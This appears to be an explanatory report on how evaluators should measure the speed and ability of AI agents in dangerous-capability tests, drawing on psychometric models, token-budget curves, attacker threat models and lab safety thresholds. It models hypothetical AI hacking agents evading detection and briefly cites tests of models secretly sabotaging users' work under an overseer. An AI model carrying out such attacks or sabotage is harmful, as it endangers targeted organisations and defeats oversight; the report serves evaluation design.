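The slow agent's ability is half a point above the task's difficulty, so its chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 62%. The quick agent's ability is two points below the difficulty, so its chance is 12%. Multiplying by the squared time ratio, as ARC-AGI-3 does with actions, divides the slow agent's result by 16 and puts the quick agent ahead.

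The squared score puts the quick agent first at every level of difficulty. The slow agent's relative advantage grows as tasks get harder, but its chance of success is never more than exp(2.5), or about 12, times the quick agent's, which is too little to offset the penalty of 16. With the plain ratio, the slow agent would score 0.16 on this task and stay ahead.

The two-trait model gives the slow agent an ability of 2 and a speed of −1.39, and the quick agent an ability of −0.5 and a speed of 0. Evaluators can use these numbers to make predictions that they couldn't make from the combined score. On an easier task with a difficulty of 0, the slow agent would succeed 88% of the time and the quick one 38%. If failed runs take as long as successful ones, the slow agent needs about 6.4 reference times per success on the original task and the quick agent about 8.4, so the slow agent would also be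 the faster attacker on average, even though each of its runs takes longer.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real test data often violate the independence assumptions. Bolsinova and Molenaar analysed a high-stakes arithmetic test in which 4,632 people answered 38 questions. The standard model fitted worse than all three alternatives that let accuracy depend on whether an answer came earlier or later than expected. In one of these, 37 of the 38 questions showed this dependence. Relatively fast answers were most often right on easier questions, and relatively slow answers on difficult ones. On some questions, people did best when they took about as long as the model predicted.

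De Boeck and Jeon found links of this kind in studies of children and adults, in educational and intelligence tests, and in tests with high and low stakes. They discuss several possible causes. Attention may wander during a test, which makes some answers slower and worse. People may also answer easy questions quickly from memory but have to reason through difficult ones.

Lyu and Bolt (2024), in *A Psychometric Perspective on the Associations between Response Accuracy and Response Time*, propose that knowledge of a particular question is another cause. A student who is average at mathematics may happen to know the sum of the angles in a triangle, while a stronger student has forgotten it. On that question, the average student will be quicker and more accurate than their general speed and ability predict. In data from 5,929 people who took a 75-question placement test, Lyu and Bolt found that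 people spent longest on questions they had about a 50% chance of getting right, and tended to be quicker on questions that were much easier or much harder for them.

Something similar could easily happen in a hacking test. If a model's training data described the flaw in one task, the model would probably be unusually fast and successful on that task. Its speed there would be weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar network.

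These violations had little effect on estimates of ability in Bolsinova and Molenaar's comparison. They estimated the same people's abilities with four models, and every correlation between the models' estimates was above 0.988. An examiner who only wanted to rank people by ability could have used the standard model and got almost the same ranking.

The standard model assumes that a test taker's speed and ability stay constant during a test. In *Bayesian Covariance Structure Modeling of Responses and Process Data*, Klotzke and Fox (2019) simulated test takers whose speed and ability varied from question to question. The model then gave a biased estimate of how much ability differed between test takers. An AI agent could also break this assumption, for example by rushing as it nears a token limit it knows about.

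### Extensions of the model

Some extensions keep the two traits and add a link between the time and accuracy of each answer. In the version by Bolsinova and Molenaar that fitted the arithmetic data best, the chance of success also depends on the difference between the actual and expected response time, and on the square of that difference. The squared term allows for questions on which answers that take about the expected time are the most accurate. On one question, the estimated link was close to zero in a model with only a linear effect but clear in the more flexible models.

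Klotzke and Fox instead model the correlations in the data directly, without first giving each person a speed and an ability. One parameter describes how similar a person's times are to one another, a second describes how similar their answers are, and a third connects the two. Each question also has a parameter for the link between the time spent on it and the answer given, a link that the standard model assumes is zero. Researchers can estimate each person's ability afterwards. Klotzke and Fox say that the method works even with fairly small samples, which would be useful for AI evaluators, who have few systems to compare.

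Hung-Yu Huang (2026), in *Unveiling local dependencies in accuracy and speed*, assumes that people switch between a faster and a slower way of answering. Each question has a separate difficulty and time demand for each way, and each person tends towards one of them. Huang applied the model to 651 people who answered 20 numeracy questions in an international survey of adult skills. The model fitted much better than the standard one, and the slower way of answering was more accurate on every question. People who answered in the faster way more often tended to have lower estimated ability (a correlation of −0.63).

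The better fit is not conclusive by itself. When Huang generated artificial data from the standard model, some version of the two-way model still scored better on a common measure of fit in 42% of cases. But in a separate check on the survey data, the standard model failed to reproduce the link between time and accuracy on many questions. In other simulations, ignoring the two ways of answering made the speed estimates clearly worse but barely affected the ability estimates. Evaluators who use the standard model should therefore trust its estimates of ability more than its estimates of speed.

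In *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*, Majumdar and Bhaktha (2026) try to explain how a test-taker arrives at an answer. ("2PL" is the IRT formula with a difficulty and a discrimination for each question.) Their model resembles the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two thresholds, but it adds a force that pulls the evidence towards a value equal to the discrimination multiplied by the gap between ability and difficulty. If the process ran forever without thresholds, the chance of the evidence being on the correct side would exactly equal the chance of a correct answer under the 2PL formula. Each question has its own threshold, so two questions can be equally difficult for someone and still take different amounts of time.

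In simulations, lowering the threshold, so that people answer on less evidence, harmed the ability estimates more than halving the number of questions did. If the same is true of AI systems, a short test with generous budgets could measure ability better than a long one with tight budgets.

The new model predicted held-out answers in mathematics data from PISA 2018, an international test of 15-year-olds, almost as well as the hierarchical model did. Its main attraction is therefore the explanation it offers, but part of that explanation looks doubtful. The model predicts that a person's slower answers will be more accurate than their faster ones on questions that are easy for them, and less accurate on questions that are hard for them. Bolsinova and Molenaar found roughly the opposite pattern in their arithmetic test. Majumdar and Bhaktha also report that the model's account of time and accuracy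 failed in places on the PISA data.

Models of this type may differ less from the hierarchical model than they seem to. De Boeck and Jeon argue that earlier diffusion models describe roughly the same two dimensions, but with efficiency and caution as the traits instead of ability and speed. Efficiency and caution could be more useful for judging danger, because an attacker can often change an AI system's caution with a setting or an instruction but can't easily change its efficiency.

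### Measuring an AI system's speed

Jo and Wilson doubt that response time means the same thing for an AI system as for a person. A person's response time reflects effort and deliberation, but for most AI systems it depends largely on the hardware, how many requests the server handles together and network delays. For example, the same model can write the same words twice as fast on a better chip.

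They suggest measuring computation instead, for example by counting reasoning tokens. This makes sense for systems that decide for themselves how much to think. They adapt the time model as follows:

log of computation = demand of the task + sensitivity × tendency to deliberate + system conditions + noise

The tendency to deliberate is a property of the AI system and is the reverse of speed, since a higher value means more computation. The sensitivity is a property of the task and measures how strongly that tendency affects it. The term for system conditions covers hardware, server load and the settings that control how the model generates text. With this term, evaluators can still use clock time as the measure if they record these conditions.

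Jo and Wilson set out this model but did not fit it to any data. Their experiment instead examines how much benchmark results depend on the way evaluators phrase the questions. They argue more broadly that test theory treats the errors that remain after allowing for ability as random, but an AI system's errors shift systematically with wording, settings and context. The number of tokens it uses could shift in the same way.

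The term for system conditions can isolate their effect only if the conditions vary separately from the models. If evaluators run every model in its own developer's harness, they can't tell whether the model or the harness caused a high token count. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, warns that its token counts are not fully comparable between harnesses. Evaluators could separate the two effects by running some models in more than one harness.

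### A fitted model for mathematics questions

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, modelled AI success and token use jointly for mathematics. They adapted the hierarchical model by replacing response time with the number of tokens a model writes before its final answer. They gave four sets of competition problems to more than 80 open-weight models, using two kinds of prompt, and had 138 test takers after removing those that never answered correctly. Nobody appears to have published results from applying this kind of joint model to AI agents that carry out long tasks, or to a dangerous capability evaluation.

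On all four sets, more able models were slower, meaning they wrote more reasoning. The correlation between ability and speed was strongly negative and became stronger as the problems got harder. Using token counts also made the ability estimates better at predicting answers to new questions, with an average error of 0.183, compared with 0.269 for a statistical model that used only right and wrong answers.

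The improvement has a drawback, because speed affects the ability estimate through the correlation. Two Qwen models show the effect on AIME25, a set of 30 hard problems. The "Thinking" version solved 15 problems with an average of 5,168 tokens, and the "Instruct" version solved 14 with an average of 5,922. Ordinary IRT ranked the Thinking version higher. The joint model reversed the order, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the Instruct version's longer reasoning. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, which lowers the scores of slow systems, the joint model tends to raise them.

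That could be dangerous in a test of an unusually efficient attacker. Suppose ability and speed have a correlation of −0.8, the value in the simulations by Xu and colleagues, and both traits have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new system has a true ability of 1 and a speed of 1. From speed alone, the joint model predicts an ability of −0.8, because fast systems in this population are usually weak. If the system then attempts 20 tasks that match its ability and does as well as its true ability predicts, the joint estimate is about 0.36. Ordinary IRT, which starts from the average of 0, gives about 0.83.

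With 200 tasks, the two estimates would be about 0.91 and 0.98, so the problem shrinks with more tasks. But tests of complete attacks have few tasks, and newer models often use fewer tokens than their predecessors, as AISI's study of hacking exercises found. When judging danger, evaluators can set the correlation to zero, which loses some precision but makes the ability estimate depend only on successes and failures.

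A single correlation may also be too simple. On one kind of task in *InfoOrgBench*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came within 3.2 points of GPT-6.1 Sol while using about a fifth as many tokens. On another, Sol scored 27.1 points higher than Sonnet and used about four times as many tokens. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models reason at length and still get hard questions wrong, which breaks the assumption that one correlation holds for all models.

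### Obstacles in danger tests

Evaluators usually have far fewer systems than the 138 test takers in that study. AISI had data on ten models for its short hacking exercises. With ten systems, an estimated correlation of −0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.95 to −0.34, even if the evaluators know every system's ability and speed exactly. With 138, the interval runs from −0.85 to −0.73. Models from the same family resemble one another, so ten models that include some from the same family may provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

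Repeated runs can help with part of this problem. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single right or wrong answer in IRT with the success rate over many attempts. In its simulations, as few as two test takers were enough to estimate the difficulty of 100 questions. But the simulated success rates were accurate to about one percentage point, which takes around 2,500 runs for a task that a system completes half the time. At AISI's average cost of $10 per run, that many runs on each of 71 hacking exercises would cost nearly $1.8 million per model. Even then, repeated runs would provide little information about how ability and speed vary together across systems.

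Budget limits are harder to handle because they can bring back the reversal that the two-trait model was meant to prevent. In the earlier example, suppose evaluators stop every run at twice the reference time, and the noise in the log times has a standard deviation of 0.5. The slow agent finishes about 8% of its runs in time, so its measured success rate falls from 62% to 5%. The quick agent finishes 92% of its runs, and its measured success rate is 11%. If the evaluators score stopped runs as failures, an IRT model estimates the slow agent's ability at −1.4 and the quick agent's at −0.6.

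A better model would treat stopped runs as censored, as Jorgensen and colleagues did for hacking tasks. The model that Xu and colleagues fitted treats the token count of every answer as complete, although they capped reasoning at 10,240 tokens.

Failed runs also make speed hard to define. A student who gets a question wrong still chose when to answer, but an agent that hasn't broken into a network may keep trying until the evaluators stop it. The length of the run then reflects the evaluators' limit more than the agent's speed. An agent that gives up early will look fast. Evaluators could estimate speed from successful runs alone, but then they would learn nothing about the speed of a system that never succeeds.

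Effort settings complicate estimates of both ability and speed. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, treats each combination of model and effort setting as a separate test taker. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated ability was 0.92 higher at high effort than at low effort, enough to raise a 50% chance of success to about 72%. For GPT-5.4 Pro, going from high to extra-high effort added only 0.01. In *InfoOrgBench*, higher effort made GPT-5.6 Terra use 12% more tokens without any measurable gain. Testing a model at only one setting may therefore underestimate the ability an attacker could get from it at another.

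This is a version of van der Linden's caution about effective ability. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) therefore defines a success rate for a stated combination of model, method, tasks, harness and budget, and does not treat it as a fixed property of the model.

In a two-trait model, refusals look like very fast failures. GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of its Cybench runs almost at once and succeeded in all the others, so its estimated speed would be wrongly high and its estimated ability wrongly low. Psychometricians have a similar problem with bored students who guess at random, and some of the models that De Boeck and Jeon review treat rapid guesses as a separate class. Refusals are easier to identify than random guesses because evaluators can usually recognise them by reading the record of the run. Evaluators can exclude refused runs from both the speed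 and ability estimates, but they would then have only 11 runs from which to estimate Sol's ability.

### Tracing ability as the budget grows

Evaluators can reset an AI system and run it on the same task with many different budgets. This is harder with people, who may remember a question they have seen before, so, as Klotzke and Fox explain, examiners often get only one answer and one response time for each person and question. If evaluators treat the AI system at each budget as a separate test taker, they can plot its ability as a function of the budget.

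Suppose the slow agent from the example has an ability of −0.5 with 1 million tokens, 1 with 10 million and 2 with 100 million. On the task with a difficulty of 1.5, it would succeed 12%, 38% and 62% of the time. At the smallest budget, it does no better than the quick agent. A success curve for that task would show the same three success rates, but evaluators can also use the ability curve to predict how often the agent would succeed on any other task whose difficulty they know.

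Truong and colleagues have done something similar with training compute. Across 6,612 saved versions of language models, they found that ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Once they knew the questions' difficulty, 50 questions per benchmark were enough for reliable estimates. Evaluators could test whether ability also rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the token budget, at least until it levels off.

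To draw such a curve, evaluators have to set the token budget themselves rather than just record how many tokens the system chose to use. De Boeck and Jeon make the same distinction for people. Giving people more time to answer improves their accuracy, but the answers they choose to spend longer on are often no more accurate. An AI system may likewise write its longest reasoning on problems it can't solve, even if a larger budget would help it on others.

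*Think More or Read More?* (2026) proposes a simple shape for the curve:

accuracy at a token limit = ceiling × share of the ceiling reached at that limit

The share starts at zero and approaches one as the limit grows. In one version, the share is the probability that a solution fits within the limit, so two numbers describe the system: its accuracy with unlimited tokens and the median length of its solutions. De Boeck and Jeon describe similar models for people, in which power is the ceiling and speed is the rate of improvement. These two traits avoid much of the difficulty with effective ability, because the ceiling doesn't depend on the system's pace.

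The formula assumes that extra tokens never hurt, since a system with a large budget could stop early and give the answer it would have given with a small one. Real systems don't always do this. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open-weight models on 60 competition problems at 32 budgets, from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then declined. An attacker could use the best budget instead of the largest, so evaluators who find such a peak should use the peak accuracy as the system's ceiling.

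A more serious problem would arise if larger budgets changed which tasks are hard. IRT gives each task one fixed difficulty, which makes abilities at different budgets comparable. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that the best model changed with the token budget on all three of its benchmarks. This could happen with fixed difficulties if some models improve faster than others, but the paper also reports that the difficulty of individual questions varied with the budget. If a long calculation is harder than recalling an obscure fact at 1,000 tokens and easier at 100,000, one set of difficulties can't describe both budgets. Evaluators can check for this by estimating the difficulties separately from short and long runs. If the order of the tasks changes substantially, they should report success curves for individual tasks instead of one ability curve.

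## What a risk decision needs to know about speed

How much weight speed deserves depends on how the harm would happen. A criminal who attacks thousands of small businesses cares about the cost of each success, while a government trying to enter one ministry's network may hardly care about that cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore recommends in its technical report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that threat models state which tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and how capable the attackers are.

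The three invented agents rank differently depending on what limits the attacker. If each action costs 50 cents and takes a minute, Agent A needs $1,000 and 33 hours 20 minutes for the full five-stage attack, and Agent C needs $25 and 50 minutes. Agent B finishes two stages in 3 hours 20 minutes for $100 and never gets further.

| What limits the attacker | Deciding quantity | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
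| Money | Cost per success, compared with the gain from an attack | C, A, B |
| A single attempt | Chance of succeeding on that attempt | A and C tie, then B; C leads if defenders are watching |
| A deadline of 24 hours | Chance of finishing in time | C first; A and B both fail |
| Only the system's ability | Highest stage reached with a very large budget | A and C tie, then B |

### Four kinds of attacker

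Money limits attackers who can try many targets and start again after each failure. Irregular explains that this is often possible in hacking because a failed attempt may leave the target unchanged, attackers are hard to identify, and defenders have to pick out real threats from a lot of harmless traffic. A criminal with $10,000 to spend can attack 10 victims with Agent A or 400 with Agent C. Both are profitable if each victim pays $2,000, but if victims pay only $800, Agent A loses money on every attack while Agent C is still very profitable.

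Dividing success by cost makes sense here because the number of victims depends on how many successes a dollar buys. Squaring the ratio would overstate the difference between agents. Agent C can attack 40 times as many victims as Agent A for the same money, but without a ceiling, its squared ratio would be 1,600 times as high.

Reliability matters most to an attacker who gets only one attempt. Irregular's example is a skilled group, often linked to a state, that targets one live system. A failure could alert the defenders, cause a political crisis or permanently close off that way in. Even with three attempts, a system that succeeds 5% of the time gives this attacker a 14% chance of success, however cheap it is to run, compared with 94% for a system that succeeds 60% of the time.

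Speed matters to this attacker if every action might trigger an alarm. If the chance of an alarm is q for each action, independently of the others, then

chance of finishing unnoticed = (1 − q)^(number of actions)

With q at 0.1%, Agent A finishes unnoticed 14% of the time and Agent C 95% of the time. With q at 0.01%, the figures are 82% and 99.5%. But q may differ between agents, because an agent can gain speed by scanning the network noisily or lose it by taking care to hide. Agent A would finish unnoticed as often as Agent C if each of its actions were about 40 times less likely to trigger an alarm.

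Evaluators should therefore measure detection directly. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk by Duvenaud (2024), describes tests of whether models can secretly sabotage their users' work, in which an overseer checks the model's work for anything suspicious. His team also showed the overseer innocent work, because people sometimes find that suspicious too. A simulated security team likewise needs to see harmless traffic, because otherwise it could catch every attack by treating all traffic as an attack.

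An attacker has a deadline if defenders will eventually notice and shut it out. If they respond after 24 hours, Agent A has finished only three stages. If they respond after 36 hours, it has finished all five and is as dangerous as Agent C. A gradual slowness penalty fits this threat poorly, since it lowers the score of an attack that finishes an hour before the deadline and still gives some credit to one that finishes an hour after.

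With a short deadline, Agent B should sometimes rank above Agent A. After eight hours, neither agent has completed the attack, but Agent B has finished two stages and Agent A only one. Agent B is then more dangerous if the second stage does harm by itself, for example by exposing customer records.

Some attackers have so much money and time that only the system's ability limits them. For these attackers, speed doesn't affect the ranking, although a low budget limit in the test could still hide what a slow system can do.

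A model's speed also matters little for many biological threats, because laboratory work takes so long. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, however, models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether participants completed several stages of the work. Faster answers would probably not have changed either result.

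An agent that never finishes can still help someone who can do the rest. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place, and asks which missing rungs the AI supplies. A gang that can do the last three stages itself might use Agent B for the first two. Whether this makes the gang more dangerous depends on whether it could already do those two without help. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without the model.

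### Making lateness a failure

Evaluators can directly test whether an agent can meet a deadline by making it fail the task if it acts too late. Researchers at Meta did this in *ARE* (2025), which introduces Gaia2, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a simulated phone. Gaia2 doesn't test dangerous capabilities, and the models in the paper are now old, but evaluators could use the same method in tests that do.

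The phone's clock keeps running while the agent reasons. In one task, the agent asks the user's colleagues who is supposed to order a cab, and has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. A program compares the agent's actions with a solution written by people. The agent fails if it acts too early or too late, outside a set window around the right moment.

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high increased its success rate from 31.9% to 69.2% on ordinary tasks, such as updating a list of contacts, but reduced it from 5.2% to 0% on the 160 timed tasks. At high effort, GPT-5 still had the best overall score of any model in the paper.

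An agent may be late because its model generates text slowly or because it makes a bad decision, such as waiting for the wrong message. To separate these causes, the researchers reran the timed tasks so that each action took exactly one second on the phone's clock, however long the model had reasoned. GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.2% to 26.7%.

Generation time therefore accounts for about a third of GPT-5's failures. Some of the other failures were due to the harness rather than bad decisions, because it allowed only one action at a time and some tasks required several at almost the same moment. The standard test also left out delays caused by server errors. Agents scored lower in separate real-time trials, largely because AI providers limited how often the agents could send requests. An attacker who rents access to a model could face the same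 limits, but one who runs a model on their own hardware would not.

A danger test could include a simulated security team that closes the agent's way in after 24 hours. Evaluators would run the test once with real generation times and once with a short fixed time for each action. Suppose Agent A takes a minute per action, with 54 seconds spent reasoning and 6 seconds waiting for the network, and its attack takes 33 hours 20 minutes. On chips twice as fast, each action would take 33 seconds and the attack would take 18 hours 20 minutes, which is within the deadline. A verdict that Agent A is too slow to be dangerous would therefore hold only until the attacker got faster chips.

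Evaluators should tell the agent about the deadline, as an attacker probably would, because the agent may then skip checks it would otherwise make. They should also let the run continue after the deadline and record any later success as late.

### Speed in safety frameworks

Most thresholds in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks concern what a system can do, and a few concern how much it accelerates AI research. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

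The definition has no limit on hours or dollars, so Agents A and C would be equally close to meeting it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) used the same wording in August, when the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. The framework may soon change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising it.

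OpenAI's biological thresholds also concern ability, such as helping a novice create a known biological threat. The framework accounts for cost indirectly. OpenAI tracks a category of danger only if, among other conditions, people could not already cause the harm with older tools at the same scale or for the same cost. The High threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove obstacles to scaling up attacks, and a very expensive system would remove few of those obstacles.

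Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has similar thresholds for weapons. One covers systems that give significant help to people with a basic technical background. Another covers systems that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's example of such a team has millions of dollars, so the price of tokens would rarely stop it.

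Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, the company added a new kind of level to its Critical Capability Levels and merged machine-learning research and misalignment into one risk area.

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a threshold for AI research that depends partly on speed. OpenAI's Critical level covers a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take four weeks instead of about 20. Anthropic's threshold is double the usual rate of progress in AI capabilities, where automation is plausibly a major cause. If the effective scale of AI systems normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean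 growing 81-fold in a year. A company that tripled its rate of progress would meet Anthropic's speed condition but not OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase.

Faster research is dangerous because every other dangerous capability could arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for it. But a slow agent can also speed up research. An agent that takes four times as long as a person on each task could double a company's pace if thousands of copies work at once. A fast agent may make little difference if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose agents make half of the work s times faster and the other half takes as long as before. Then

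overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ s)

Making half of the work ten times faster makes the whole only 1.8 times faster, and no speedup of that half could make the whole more than twice as fast. To make research five times faster overall, agents would have to speed up more than 80% of the work. For the same reason, doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that its threshold refers to progress, after readers said the wording was unclear.

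Models can also meet this threshold in Anthropic's policy if they could replace the company's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. Cost works as a budget limit here, so a system that costs four times as much as the staff meets the condition as fully as one that costs half as much.

A rate of progress is hard to measure, and observers can disagree about whether a company has reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on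 its overall progress and "on what we expect from future models". The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

### The case for a single number

A numerical threshold makes it easier for outsiders to check whether a developer has followed its own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The commentary on Google DeepMind's framework criticises it for relying on the company's internal judgment with little outside accountability. A single number also gives readers the ranking they usually want. If evaluators choose the formula in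 advance, a developer can't emphasise whichever measure makes its model look safest.

A number is useful as a threshold only if evaluators can explain why danger begins there. Duvenaud says his team at Anthropic spent months considering thresholds that combined levels of hacking, planning and social engineering skill, but felt it could not defend them. The team switched to more realistic tests and estimated what the results would mean over hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year of use. A score that combines speed and success raises a similar difficulty, because nobody can tell from a score of 25% alone whether an attack would succeed or what it would cost.

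Thresholds can be checkable without a combined score. Irregular suggests listing the different sets of skills that would each be enough to carry out a threat. A system poses the risk if it has every skill in at least one set, and being very good at one skill can't make up for lacking another. Evaluators could treat speed in the same way by setting a separate condition for each kind of attacker before the test:

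- **Limited money:** the cost per success is below $2,000.
- **One attempt:** the system completes the attack unnoticed in at least half of its runs.
- **A deadline:** it completes the attack within 24 hours in at least a tenth of its runs.
- **Large resources:** it completes the attack at least twice with the largest budget in the test.

If each action has a 0.1% chance of triggering an alarm, Agent C meets all four conditions, Agent A meets those for limited money and large resources, and Agent B meets none. Given enough runs, a system that meets any of the other conditions will also meet the one for large resources, so that condition shows whether anyone could use the system to cause serious harm, and the others show who else could. If only well-funded groups could use the system, the developer's priority may be preventing theft of the model's weights. If ordinary criminals could afford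 it, the developer also needs to control who can use the public version.

The exact limits still require judgment, but people can debate whether criminals would pay $2,000 for a successful attack much more easily than whether a combined score of 25% is too high. Irregular recommends basing cost limits on the resources of the attackers in the threat model. Readers who want a ranking can have a separate one for each kind of attacker.

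### A minimal report

A report that supports these decisions needs only five results:

- the highest stage the system reached, and in how many runs;
- the success rate for the whole attack, with a margin of error;
- the success curve up to the largest budget, and whether it was still rising there;
- the cost per success for each task, or a lower bound if every run failed;
- any combined score, with its formula and the results for other exponents and weights.

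Suppose evaluators give each invented agent 12 runs with a limit of 10,000 actions, and Agent B keeps trying until it reaches the limit. The report would look like this:

| Result | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest stage | 5, in 12 of 12 runs | 2, in 12 of 12 runs | 5, in 12 of 12 runs |
| Success rate for the whole attack | 100% (at least 78%) | 0% (at most 22%) | 100% (at least 78%) |
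| Success curve | Rises to 100% at 2,000 actions | Stays at 0% up to 10,000 actions | Rises to 100% at 50 actions |
| Cost per success | $1,000 | More than $22,000 | $25 |
| Combined score, ARC-AGI-3 formula | 6.25% | 20% | 100% |

The bounds use 95% confidence. Evaluators should also state the harness, the effort setting and the number of refusals, since each can change the results. CSIS would add who the attacker is, what people still have to do themselves, and whether the same capability helps defenders.

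The combined score's row is the only one that ranks Agent B ahead of Agent A. Evaluators could test the score by trying exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2 with each of three sets of weights: equal, rising from 1 to 5, and doubling at every stage. Agent C comes first in all nine combinations, so its lead doesn't depend on these choices. Agent A beats Agent B in five and loses in four, so evaluators should not use the combined score to decide which of the two is more dangerous.
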